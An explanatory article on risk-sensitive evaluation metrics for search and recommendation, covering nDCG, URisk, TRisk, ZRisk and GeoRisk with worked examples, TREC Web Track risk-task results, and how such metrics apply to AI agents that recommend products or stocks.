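# Risk-sensitive ranking metrics and the evaluation of AI agents that recommend

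## What does a ranking metric measure, and what does its average leave out?

A ranking metric is a formula that scores the quality of an ordered list of results. People who build search engines, shops and streaming services need these scores to decide whether a new version ranks items better than the old one. Normally they score the list for each query and take the mean over all queries. That mean can go up while some users get far worse results than before, and it can stay high while the lists contain harmful items. Search researchers have built risk-sensitive and safety-aware metrics to catch these failures, and a few groups now apply the same ideas to AI agents that recommend products or choose among tools.

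### How a test collection works

Most published research on search quality relies on a test collection. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, lists its three parts: a set of documents, a set of topics, and a set of judgments of which documents are relevant to which topics. A topic is a written statement of what somebody wants to find. Each topic usually comes with a single query, so researchers use "topic" and "query" almost interchangeably. A developer loads the documents into a system, submits the queries and saves the ranked list for each one. These lists are together called a run. A program then looks up each returned document in the judgments, computes a score for each query and averages the scores.

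The judgments take the most work to collect. For the second Cranfield collection, an early model for modern test collections, Cyril Cleverdon asked researchers who had recently published papers to write down the question their paper addressed and to rate each of its references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against every question. Nobody can do that for the web. TREC, the yearly retrieval experiments run by the US standards institute NIST, instead uses pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that at least one participating system ranked near the top. *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of about 733 million pages, 50 topics and 61 runs from 15 groups. The plan was to judge the top 20 pages of every run, but for 21 of the topics the assessors had time to judge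 only the top 10. Pages outside the pool have no grade, and researchers commonly count them as not relevant.

A relevance grade is the number a judge gives an item for how well it serves the request. In the 2013 Web Track, the top grade was 4, for the home page of something the query names. A page with some information on the topic, even if very little, got 1, and a page with nothing useful got 0. Spam and junk got −2.

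### nDCG on a three-item list

To get from grades to a score, many researchers use normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. The idea goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, who started from the observation that large collections overwhelm users with output, so a system should find the highly relevant documents and put them first. nDCG is the sum of the relevance grades in a list, discounted by position, divided by the best sum any ordering could reach. A few versions exist. The one that Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, considers probably the most widely used is

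$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{l} g(r)/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{l} g^*(r)/\log_2(r+1)}$$

where $g(r)$ is the grade of the item at position $r$, $g^*(r)$ is the grade at that position in an ideal list that sorts all the relevant items from best to worst, and $l$ is the number of positions that count. (nDCG@10 means $l = 10$.)

Suppose a judge grades three products 3, 2 and 1 for a request, and a system returns them in the order 1, 3, 2.

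| Position | Divide by | Grade in the system's list | Discounted | Grade in the ideal list | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 3 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 3 | 1.893 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Sum | | | 3.893 | | 4.762 |

The score is 3.893 / 4.762, or 0.82. Mistakes near the top lower the score more than those further down. Swapping the first two items of the ideal list gives 0.92, while swapping the last two gives 0.97. The ideal list also includes relevant items that the system failed to return, so if the catalog held a second product with grade 3, the score for the same three-item answer would drop to 0.66.

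nDCG figures from different papers may not be comparable. In the original version, which Sanderson works through, the first two positions carry no discount, and the list above would score 0.93. In a later version that puts extra weight on the highest grades it would score 0.74. Sanderson also passes on an oddity that Al-Maskari and colleagues noticed. If a topic has only three partly relevant documents and a system ranks them first, it scores a perfect 1, exactly as it would for three highly relevant ones. So nDCG measures how close a list comes to the best ordering available, which is not quite the same as how much good the list does anybody.

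### Agents that recommend

A recommending agent is a language model that calls tools, may keep a memory, and returns a ranked list or acts on its own choice. *The Future is Agentic* (Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) emphasizes who controls the steps. A full agent decides as it goes whether to look up more products, ask the user a question, check a rule, revise its ranking or stop. A language model that answers a single prompt for five movies is not a full agent, nor is a program that always retrieves product descriptions and then writes an answer from them. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, though, since a fixed pipeline can still call tools and keep a memory. In its running example, a shopper planning a Mickey Mouse birthday party mentions that the food must be gluten free, and later wants a bigger cake and some balloons. The agent has to apply the dietary rule in every later search.

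The output of such an agent can look much like a page of search results. *CONV-FINRE* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for stock advice from the decisions of ten people over 23 steps each. At every step, a language model gets an introductory interview with the investor, current market data and the conversation so far, and must rank ten stocks for that person. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replays these conversations with agents that fetch market data and news through tools and keep a short record of the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints. In each turn, the agent can reason and call tools for up to six rounds before returning a ranked list, which *AgentDrift* scores with the nDCG formula above.

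That formula doesn't depend on how the list was produced, so it also applies to an agent that recommends products in conversation. A turn of the conversation replaces the query, products replace documents, and experts' grades replace the assessors' judgments. The formula also works for an agent that ranks tools before calling one, and an agent that takes a single action in effect returns a list of length one.

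Ranking metrics fit agents that recommend less well in some respects. Somebody has to decide what the grades stand for, and that is less obvious with advice than with web pages. Wang and colleagues use four reference rankings: the user's actual choice, a calculated balance of return and risk, recent returns alone, and risk avoidance alone. Models that did well against the calculated balance often failed to match what users chose. Ellen Voorhees of NIST describes the topics of a test collection as a sample of the questions users might ask, assumed to be independent of one another. The turns of one conversation are not independent, because a mistake that enters the agent's memory can affect every list that follows. A score for the final list also leaves out how the agent produced it, and Maragheh and Deldjoo would add measures of tool calls, memory, delay and cost.

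### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two new systems, A and B, are candidates to replace a baseline system that scores 0.40 on each of five queries. A new system's win or loss on a query is the amount by which it scores above or below the baseline.

| Query | Baseline | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
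| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A and B have the same mean score. But A beats the baseline by 0.10 on four queries and ties on the fifth, while B has two large wins, two ties and a loss of 0.30 on query 5. If B replaced the baseline, a user who typed query 5 would get results that score a quarter as high.

Real runs behave like this invented example. Sanderson compares three TREC runs, a, b and c, whose mean average precision is 0.281, 0.324 and 0.373. (Average precision only separates relevant from not relevant.) The two increases are about the same size, but they are spread very differently across queries. The scores of a and b rise and fall together, and a never beats b by much. Run c is notably worse than b on 10 of the 50 queries and makes up for it with large gains elsewhere. A one-sided t-test of c against b gives p = 0.036, so most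 experimenters would call the improvement significant, but the test doesn't measure whether those ten losses are acceptable. Sanderson imagines one manager who rejects c because of them and another who installs it because it does better on queries where b did very badly. Both decisions seem reasonable. Most pairs of runs look like a and b, according to work by Harman and Buckley that Sanderson cites, though pairs like b and c are not exceptional.

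Query difficulty partly explains why a system scores badly on some queries. Culpepper, Faggioli and colleagues, in *Do Hard Topics Exist?*, ran 144 search configurations on three collections and estimated how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores. The topic had an effect size between 0.76 and 0.82, and the choice of system only 0.11 to 0.22. A low score therefore proves little by itself, since every system may do badly on that query. But the interaction between topic and system, meaning the tendency of a particular system to do unusually well or badly on particular topics, had an effect size between 0.34 and 0.44, larger than that of the system in all three collections. Systems differ more in which topics they do well on than in how good they are overall, and the mean shows only the overall difference. Comparing a system with a baseline on the same query helps account for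 difficulty. If the baseline scores 0.40 on query 5 and B scores 0.10, the query's difficulty can't fully explain B's low score.

How difficult a topic appears depends on how the query is worded. Culpepper and colleagues had many wordings for each topic, and by choosing among them they could put the topics in almost any order of difficulty. When a system fails on a query, the cause may be the wording rather than the topic.

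A similar pattern appears with agents. In a pilot study on Amazon product data, Maragheh and Deldjoo compared a single call to a language model with pipelines of several agents, using the same user histories and candidate products. On representative samples of users, the single call offered the better trade-off between quality and cost. The pipelines helped mainly users with very varied histories, a benefit that an average over all users could easily hide.

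A bad result on one query in five can matter even if the other results make up for it on average. Voorhees gave the classic reason when TREC set up its Robust Track, a series of experiments on poorly performing topics: "Users remember abject failures." On this view, a relatively small number of failures is enough to make a user mistrust a system and stop using it, but an average over topics barely penalizes them.

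Reporting the spread as well as the mean distinguishes A from B, whose standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.25. Hosseini, Cox and colleagues argue for a measure of this kind in *Measuring the Variability in Effectiveness of a Retrieval System*. But nearly half of B's variance comes from queries 1 and 2, where B did best, so a penalty on variance would lower B's score for its successes about as much as for its failure. Other measures treat good and bad results differently. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, Voorhees (2005) found a geometric mean promising because it gives more weight to poorly performing topics. The 2013 Web Track used a score called URisk, which counts losses against a baseline more heavily than wins.

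### A harmful item in a list that scores well

Averaging a metric across queries hides differences in quality between them. If the grades don't record that an item is harmful, even the score for a single query won't reflect the harm.

The earlier list, with grades 1, 3 and 2, scored 0.82. If its items are stocks and the grades measure how good each stock is in general, the score stays at 0.82 even when the stock with grade 3 is far too risky for the person asking. Worse, an agent that moved that stock up to first place would raise its score to 0.97. This is a practical problem for agents that give financial advice. *Sell Me This Stock* says that metrics like nDCG "only score general relevance", so risky and safe stocks score alike.

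The gap is usually narrower in web search, because a judge is unlikely to give spam a high grade, but it still exists. The assessors of the 2013 Web Track marked junk pages −2, but the graded measures treated −2 as 0, the same as a harmless off-topic page. If a junk page is in fourth place, below three relevant pages in perfect order, nDCG is still 1.00.

The two faults can occur separately. Suppose each of system A's five lists contains a harmful product with a respectable grade. The numbers in the table would not change and A would still never fall below the baseline, so no amount of extra weight on bad queries would reveal the problem. System B, meanwhile, might return only safe products on query 5 and still be useless for that query.

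Different families of metric therefore deal with the two faults. For uneven quality, an evaluator can take the per-query scores that a test collection already provides and either compare them with a baseline or look only at the worst. For harmful items, someone must judge the items again for safety before a metric can withhold credit from the unsafe ones or count how often they appear. With agents, this second judgment often depends on the user as well as the item, since a stock that is too risky for one investor may suit another.

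## How do you penalize a system for doing worse than a baseline?

Scores that penalize a system for doing worse than a baseline grew out of research on query expansion, a technique that adds related words to a user's query so that the system also finds pages with different vocabulary. Automatic systems usually run the original query, treat the first 10 or 50 results as relevant, and search again with words typical of those results added to the query. For example, someone might type "python care" to find out how to keep a snake. If the first results are mostly about snakes, the system may add "terrarium" and "humidity", and the second search finds more good pages. If they are mostly about the programming language, it adds "code" and "library", and the second search is worse than the first.

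*Estimating Robust Query Models with Convex Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2008) described query expansion methods as consistently helpful on average but highly unstable, with very poor results on some individual queries. *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2009) measured the problem on 700 queries from six TREC collections, using the expansion method built into the Indri search engine. Expansion raised mean average precision by 14.4% over the six collections. On the web collection wt10g, the gain was 5.2%, but expansion hurt slightly more queries than it helped, and the queries it hurt lost 59 relevant documents from their top 20 results.

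The remedy borrows from finance, where investors spread money over different industries so that one bad bet doesn't ruin the portfolio. A program called REXP takes the candidate words from any expansion method and looks for a set with a high total weight, after subtracting a penalty for words whose value is uncertain. It keeps the user's own words at a high weight and avoids sets that all relate to one part of the query. If every addition looks too risky, it leaves the query unchanged. On wt10g, REXP raised the gain from 5.2% to 14.0% and cut the lost documents from 59 to 29. Over the six collections, it reduced such losses by between 21% and 77% while average precision stayed level or improved, at least with this expansion method as the starting point.

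### Risk-reward curves

To make such differences visible, Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Accounting for Stability of Retrieval Algorithms using Risk-Reward Curves*, proposed plotting what a method gains against what it loses. An expansion method has a setting that runs from 0 (use only the original query) to 1 (use only the expansion). An evaluator tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and each trial gives one point on a graph. The height of the point is the percentage gain in mean average precision over all queries. Its distance to the right is the number of relevant documents lost on the queries that expansion made worse, so gains on other queries can't cancel the losses. Every curve starts at the origin, where the method changes nothing, and a curve that runs higher and further to the left is better. (The papers call this setting α, but it is unrelated to the α in URisk below.)

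On the TREC 1&2 collection, ordinary expansion and REXP raise mean average precision by similar amounts at the usual setting of 0.5: 31.9% and 33.2%. But ordinary expansion loses 117 relevant documents from the top 20, while REXP loses 27.

Collins-Thompson preferred curves to a count of queries helped and hurt, because a count ignores the size of each change. But the curves have drawbacks. The loss is measured in documents, so a query with many relevant documents counts for more than a query with few. Two curves can also cross, as they briefly do in one of the six collections, and then neither method is better throughout. Finally, a curve doesn't provide the single number that a program needs to maximize when training a ranking model.

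### The URisk formula

Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012), in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, supplied such a number. Their complaint was broader than query expansion: new ranking models often gain on average while hurting many queries. They trained models on an objective that balances the gains against the harm, and found significantly fewer of the worst failures, with average quality on par with the best models of the time. They called the objective $T_\alpha$, but the name that stuck, as Benham, Moffat and Culpepper recount in *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, was the one TREC gave it a year later, URisk:

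$$\text{URisk}_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum \text{wins} - (1+\alpha)\sum \text{losses}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries, and wins and losses are both positive amounts. The evaluator chooses α, and the metric multiplies each loss by 1 + α. At α = 0 a loss counts as much as a win, and URisk is the difference between the two systems' mean scores. At α = 1 a loss counts double, and at α = 5 it counts six times as much. Benham and colleagues warn that people are likely to think α = 2 doubles the weight of a loss, when it triples it.

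Losses have a weight of 1 + α because α measures only the extra penalty. *Optimizing a ranker for a risk-oriented objective*, a patent filed in 2011 and granted in 2017, gives one version of the objective as average performance minus α times average loss. A loss already lowers average performance once, so subtracting α times its size brings its total weight to 1 + α.

Systems A and B from the previous section have the same mean over five queries, but their URisk scores differ as soon as α is above zero:

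| System | Sum of wins | Sum of losses | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.22 |

B's score at α = 5 is (0.70 − 6 × 0.30) / 5 = −0.22. Each increase of 1 in α lowers the score by 0.06, which is B's average loss per query, so B's URisk is 0.08 − 0.06α. It reaches zero at an α of about 1.3. From any system's URisk at two values of α, a reader can work out its average win and average loss per query.

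The TREC overviews of 2013 and 2014 both print the formula with a sign error. Collins-Thompson and colleagues define the change on a query as the system's score minus the baseline's, so losses are negative, but then subtract (1 + α) times their sum. Taken literally, the formula raises the score for losses and would give B 0.50 at α = 5. The software evidently applied the penalty correctly, because the published scores fall as α rises. Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald, in *Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, avoid the error by writing each loss as the baseline's score minus the system's.

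The name URisk is also misleading, because a high score is good. Benham and colleagues propose reversing the sign so that a higher number means more risk.

URisk adds up the sizes of wins and losses but ignores how they are spread over queries. One loss of 0.30 lowers the score as much as three losses of 0.10, although Benham and colleagues cite evidence that users don't notice small drops. Likewise, a system with one win of 0.40 and four ties would get 0.08, the same as A. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014) say in *TREC 2014 Web Track Guidelines* that the evaluation should favor systems that win on a larger share of queries, but URisk can't do that by itself. They also say they will report other figures, including the share of topics on which a run falls below the baseline and the average loss over the worst quarter of failures.

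The patent describes variants that ignore drops smaller than some threshold, give common queries more weight, or count only the top few positions, but TREC used the plain version.

### One run at four penalties

A group at Bauhaus University Weimar entered a run called webisnaive in the 2013 risk task, with no special processing to limit its losses. TREC's *Web Track results* give its URisk on several underlying metrics, shown in the table below. ERR, or expected reciprocal rank, models a user who reads down the list and stops when satisfied, so it depends heavily on the first few results. ERR-IA is a variant for queries that can stand for several needs.

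| Underlying metric | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.010 | −0.048 | −0.282 | −0.574 |
| ERR@20 | −0.004 | −0.049 | −0.227 | −0.449 |
| ERR-IA@20 | 0.025 | −0.081 | −0.503 | −1.030 |

The ranked lists are the same in every column. On nDCG@20 the run is slightly better than the baseline on average, with an average win of 0.069 per query and an average loss of 0.058. Even a small extra weight on losses makes the score negative, and α = 10 makes the run look much worse than the baseline. The ERR-IA figure of −1.030 can't be read as a difference in quality, since two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. A URisk figure means little unless it is reported with its α and underlying metric.

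### The TREC risk tasks

The 2013 Web Track was the first to compare many groups' systems in this way, with 27 risk runs from 11 groups. The baseline was an Indri run with a spam filter and query expansion, so groups had to avoid losses against a system that already took the kind of risk that had prompted the research.

Collins-Thompson and colleagues summarized ERR@10 results for all 15 groups in the track, including those that entered only ordinary runs. Twelve groups scored above zero at α = 0, nine at α = 1, only the Technion at α = 5, and none at α = 10. This summary presents the groups' results favorably, because the organizers picked each group's best result separately for each α. A run identical to the baseline always scores exactly zero, so it would have ranked first at α = 10.

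The summary also includes two real systems that resemble A and B. Systems from the University of Glasgow and one of two University of Delaware groups improved on the baseline by nearly the same amount, 0.062 and 0.061, but at α = 5 Glasgow scored −0.101 and Delaware −0.011.

The organizers asked each group for a set of runs tuned to different values of α, which would have shown how much average quality a system must give up to avoid losses. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) reports that too few groups did so for a meaningful analysis. The task's results therefore can't show whether a search system gets safer when its developers increase the penalty. The earlier experiments with REXP and with the models of Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson provide better evidence on this.

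For 2014 the organizers fixed α at 5 and varied the baseline. They supplied one run from Indri and another from Terrier, a search engine developed at Glasgow, and asked each group for runs tuned to each of these and to a baseline of its own choice. Participation fell to 12 risk runs from five groups. Every run scored below zero against both official baselines and every baseline the groups had chosen, 59 comparisons in all.

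A run could be good on average and still score below zero. UDInfoWebRiskTR, from Delaware, had the highest mean ERR@20 of any run in the summary of that year's best results. According to TREC's *Web Track, Risk-sensitive Task results*, it beat the Terrier baseline by 0.045 on average and the Indri baseline by 0.080, but at α = 5 its scores were −0.106 and −0.057 respectively. The figures imply that its total gains over Indri were about four times its total losses, and at α = 5 a run needs six times to break even. It was also a manual run, meaning that people had intervened at some stage. So were the two runs that came next when the organizers averaged over both baselines.

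The ranking of runs also depends on the underlying metric. The organizers named ERR-IA as the task's basic metric, but the URisk scores in their overview match ERR@20. On ERR@20, UDInfoWebRiskTR has a better average over the two baselines than ICTNET14RSR1, a run from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but on ERR-IA@20, ICTNET14RSR1 scores higher against each baseline. On a variant of average precision, which covers more of the list, UDInfoWebRiskTR stays above zero even at α = 5. So the finding that every run failed to break even holds for ERR@20 but doesn't necessarily hold for other metrics.

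A system that could predict which queries it would handle worse than the baseline could return the baseline's results for those and its own for the rest. In 2014 three groups tried to predict how well six of their runs would do on each topic. The organizers compared the predicted and actual order of topics using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.04 for predictions of the baseline's scores, 0.03 for the run's own scores and 0.07 for the difference between them. Earlier work on web topics had usually reached between 0.1 and 0.5. The 0.07 is an average of five values that range from −0.06 to 0.22, so it is hard to tell from chance, though Collins-Thompson and colleagues found it encouraging that it was slightly higher than the other two.

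### How the baseline changes the ranking

The run ICTNET14RSR1 ranked first of 12 against the Indri baseline, scoring −0.017, and ninth against the Terrier baseline, scoring −0.256. TREC's results list Indri as the baseline the run's developers had tuned it to. The run's average win on ERR@20 was roughly 0.04 against either baseline, but its average loss was 0.009 against Indri and 0.050 against Terrier.

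The two baselines, Terrier and Indri, differ considerably on individual queries. Terrier had the higher mean ERR@20 (0.189 against 0.153), and their scores were more than 0.10 apart on 17 of the 50 topics. Terrier beat Indri by at least half on 18 topics, and Indri beat Terrier by that margin on six.

The same Chinese group entered three risk runs, and each did best of the three against a different baseline. ICTNET14ADR2, in the last column, is one of the group's own ordinary runs.

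| Run | Against Indri | Against Terrier | Against ICTNET14ADR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICTNET14RSR1 | −0.017 | −0.256 | −0.311 |
| ICTNET14RSR2 | −0.120 | −0.181 | −0.304 |
| ICTNET14RSR3 | −0.159 | −0.210 | −0.013 |

In one sense this is a success, since the organizers wanted systems that could adapt to different baselines. It also means that any one of these runs is the safest only relative to a particular baseline.

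Tuning isn't the only cause of these reversals. Dinçer and colleagues found similar ones among eight leading runs from the 2012 Web Track, which predates the risk task. The run with the highest mean ERR@20, uogTrA44xi, dropped to fourth when they computed URisk at α = 5 against an Indri baseline, and srchvrs12c09 rose from second to first. They then used each of the eight runs in turn as the baseline, with α = 10. Against irra12c, uogTrA44xi was first and srchvrs12c09 fourth. The rankings varied significantly across the eight baselines (p = 0.0003).

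Their explanation is that URisk favors systems whose scores go up and down on the same queries as the baseline's. srchvrs12c09 tends to do well and badly where Indri does, while uogTrA44xi and irra12c both use Terrier. Systems A and B show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the baseline still averages 0.40, but does well on queries 1 and 2 and badly on query 5:

| Query | New baseline | System A | System B |
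|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Now B has four wins of 0.10 and a tie, while A has wins that add up to 0.70 and losses that add up to 0.30. Their URisk scores have swapped, although neither system has changed. At α = 5, B gets 0.08 and A gets −0.22.

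Both verdicts are reasonable. If users already get results that score 0.10 on query 5, they lose nothing by switching to B, whereas switching to A would spoil their results on queries 1 and 2. URisk measures what users would lose by moving from one system to another, not how bad the new system's results are. A system can therefore have no losses and still be useless on every query where the baseline was useless.

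Dinçer and colleagues compare the proper use of URisk to a before-and-after experiment, in which the baseline is the same system without the change under test. Collins-Thompson's work on expansion had this form, with the original query as the baseline. Deciding whether to release a new version of a search engine also has this form, and the patent gives the previous release as an example of a baseline. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (2025) calls comparison with a baseline "the common practice" among risk metrics for search.

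A contest between unrelated systems has no natural before-and-after comparison. Dinçer and colleagues suggest building a baseline from many systems, for example from their mean score on each topic. They also consider scoring each system against a baseline that its own developers declare, which would restore the before-and-after comparison but make scores hard to compare between groups. In the 2014 results, for example, ICTNET14RSR3 scored −0.013 against its group's own run, and UDInfoWebRiskTR scored −0.065 against one of Delaware's. Because the baselines differ, we can't tell from these scores which system would be safer to install.

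## Can a risk score separate a real danger from noise or an odd baseline?

A low URisk score can be due to chance, since another sample of queries would produce different wins and losses. In the running example, system B falls below the flat baseline of 0.40 on one query out of five, so its URisk depends heavily on whether that query happens to be in the sample. To allow for this, Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis (2014), in *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, introduced TRisk, which divides URisk by its standard error:

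$$\text{TRisk}_\alpha = \frac{\text{URisk}_\alpha}{s_\alpha/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries, and $s_\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the differences from the baseline after multiplying each loss by 1 + α. The standard error, $s_\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, estimates how much URisk would vary from one sample of queries to the next. At α = 0, TRisk is the t statistic of the paired t test.

For B at α = 5, the weighted differences are 0.40, 0.30, 0, 0 and −1.80. Their mean is −0.22 and their standard deviation is 0.90, which gives a standard error of 0.40.

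| System | α | URisk | Standard error | TRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.5 |

If the true URisk were zero, TRisk would fall outside the range −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time with 50 queries. An evaluator therefore treats a value below −2 as a real risk at the chosen α, a value above 2 as a real reward, and anything in between as inconclusive. With five queries, the threshold rises to about 2.8. A's TRisk passes that threshold, but B's falls far short, so these five queries can't establish that B is dangerous.

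Increasing the penalty α doesn't help. It lowers B's URisk but also widens the gap between query 5 and the other queries, so B's TRisk approaches −1 without ever passing it. The same limit applies to any system with a single loss, even among thousands of queries. With 50 queries, a system has to lose on at least four before its TRisk can drop below −2, however large the losses are. TRisk can therefore detect recurring harm, but an agent that gave one ruinous recommendation in 50 conversations would never show a significant risk, so someone has to find that case by reading the results.

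In a 15-topic example from Benham (2023), *Inferential Risk Measures in Information Retrieval*, a new system wins on three topics and loses on ten. Counting each loss five times moves the average difference from −0.25 to −1.48, but moves the t statistic only from −2.6 to −3.6.

Fifty topics are also often too few to show a significant risk or reward. When Benham and colleagues compared eight leading runs from the 2012 Web Track with an Indri baseline at α = 1, TRisk ranged from −1.70 to 1.29, so none of the eight results was significant. They also warn against ranking systems by TRisk, because each value has its own standard error.

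TRisk is more informative when it compares a system with a modified version of itself. In *Revisiting Spam Filtering in Web Search*, Gallagher, Mackenzie and Culpepper tested filters that remove pages with poor spam scores. On 199 topics from an older web crawl, a strict filter raised the mean nDCG@10 of a basic ranking method from 0.150 to 0.171. Scores rose by more than 10% on 79 topics and fell by more than 10% on 56. TRisk at α = 2 was −2.59, a significant risk despite the higher mean. A milder filter had a better mean, 0.182, and a better TRisk, −0.60. With a stronger ranking method, even the strict filter showed no significant risk. On a newer crawl, every filter lowered the mean and carried a significant risk. A filter's risk depends on the collection and the ranking method, so a finding of no significant risk in one setting may not hold in another.

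### Heavy penalties and the t test

The t test assumes that the average of the weighted differences would roughly follow a bell curve over repeated samples. Multiplying only the losses stretches one side of the data. In 50 randomly chosen pairs of runs from the 2012 Web Track, Benham found that the asymmetry grew with the loss weight, and the average asymmetry passed a common rule-of-thumb limit when losses counted four times.

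Benham then compared the t test's confidence interval with four bootstrap intervals. Bootstrapping redraws the queries at random, with repeats, and recomputes the average each time. With 100,000 redraws and no extra penalty, the five intervals were almost the same. At loss weights of 5 and 10 they differed, because the t interval stays symmetric while the redrawn averages develop a long tail on the side of risk. The differences were smaller with 249 topics than with 50. Benham recommends a bootstrap interval that corrects for bias and skew. No ground truth is available to confirm that this interval is right, but it relies on fewer assumptions that a heavy penalty is likely to break.

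### ZRisk and GeoRisk

A significance test does not protect against an odd baseline. At α = 5, with the uneven baseline from the previous section, B has a TRisk of 4.0 and A has a TRisk of −0.7.

Dinçer and colleagues tried their remedy on the 2012 runs, using the mean, median or best score on each topic as the baseline. The ranking by URisk matched the ranking by mean ERR@20 almost exactly. Across six rankings of nine runs, the only difference was that the last two runs swapped places in one of them. The researchers doubted whether a contest between unrelated systems can measure risk separately from average quality.

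Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis (2016), in *Risk-Sensitive Evaluation and Learning to Rank Using Multiple Baselines*, proposed ZRisk, which borrows from the chi-squared statistic. The calculation starts from a table with a row for each system and a column for each query. Here the pool consists of A, B and both baselines:

| System | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
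| Flat baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Uneven baseline | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Total | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 8.80 |

The expected score of a system on a query is its row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. It allows for how good the system is and how hard the query is. For B on query 5, it is 2.40 × 1.00 / 8.80, or 0.27. The standardized residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the square root of the expected score:

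$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - e_{ij}}{\sqrt{e_{ij}}}$$

B's actual score on query 5 is 0.10, so its residual there is −0.33. The division gives a shortfall more weight on a hard query, where the expected score is low. ZRisk adds up the positive residuals and subtracts (1 + α) times the total size of the negative ones.

| System | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | ZRisk, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
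| A | −0.19 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −1.48 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.33 | −2.34 |

ZRisk ignores overall quality. A system whose scores were proportional to the column totals would get a ZRisk of zero, however low those scores were. GeoRisk therefore combines it with the system's mean score:

$$\text{GeoRisk}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{mean score} \times \Phi(\text{ZRisk}_\alpha/N)}$$

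The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, so it turns ZRisk per query into a number between 0 and 1. For A, ZRisk per query is −0.30, Φ is 0.38, and GeoRisk is the square root of 0.48 × 0.38, which is 0.43. B's GeoRisk is 0.39.

Comparing A and B against each baseline separately gave opposite results, while the pool gives a single result. Using many baselines prevents any one unusual system from determining the outcome, but the outcome still depends on which systems are in the pool. Replacing the flat baseline with a second copy of the uneven one lowers A to 0.41 and raises B to 0.44. Several similar runs from one group could shift a contest's ranking in the same way.

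A "loss" here means a score below the system's expected score. B's 0.40 on query 3 counts as a loss, although B beats one baseline there and ties with the other, because the formula uses B's own total to calculate an expected score of 0.44. A system's expected scores across all queries always add up to its actual total, so it can avoid losses only if its strengths and weaknesses match the pool's.

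GeoRisk can penalize an improvement. Suppose A's score on query 5 rises from 0.40 to a perfect 1.00 and nothing else changes. Its mean rises from 0.48 to 0.60, but its GeoRisk at α = 5 falls from 0.43 to 0.42. The higher total raises A's expected scores on the other four queries, and its actual scores fall short on all of them. A developer who relied on GeoRisk alone could therefore reject an improvement that leaves no user worse off.

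In real data, GeoRisk may depend mostly on a run's mean score. For the eight leading runs of 2012, Benham and colleagues report ZRisk values at α = 1 that work out to between −0.11 and −0.17 per query. Φ therefore varies only from 0.43 to 0.46, while the runs' mean ERR@20 varies from 0.17 to at least 0.29.

The thresholds of −2 and 2 don't carry over to ZRisk either. Benham treats ZRisk as a significance test. In one comparison with a loss weight of 5, all 15 entries, including the systems already in use, came out as risky, with values between 9 and 26. The chi-squared statistic is designed for counts, not search scores. If an evaluator wrote every score as a percentage instead of a fraction, ZRisk would be ten times as large.

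Published GeoRisk figures also need careful reading. Benham and colleagues put a ZRisk with its sign reversed into Φ, so their GeoRisk rewards risk instead of penalizing it. In their results for a 2018 news collection, one new system has a lower mean than the system in use (0.231 against 0.236) and a worse ZRisk, yet the two get the same GeoRisk. With the original formula, the system in use would have the higher GeoRisk, 0.293 against 0.285.

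### A Bayesian estimate of risk

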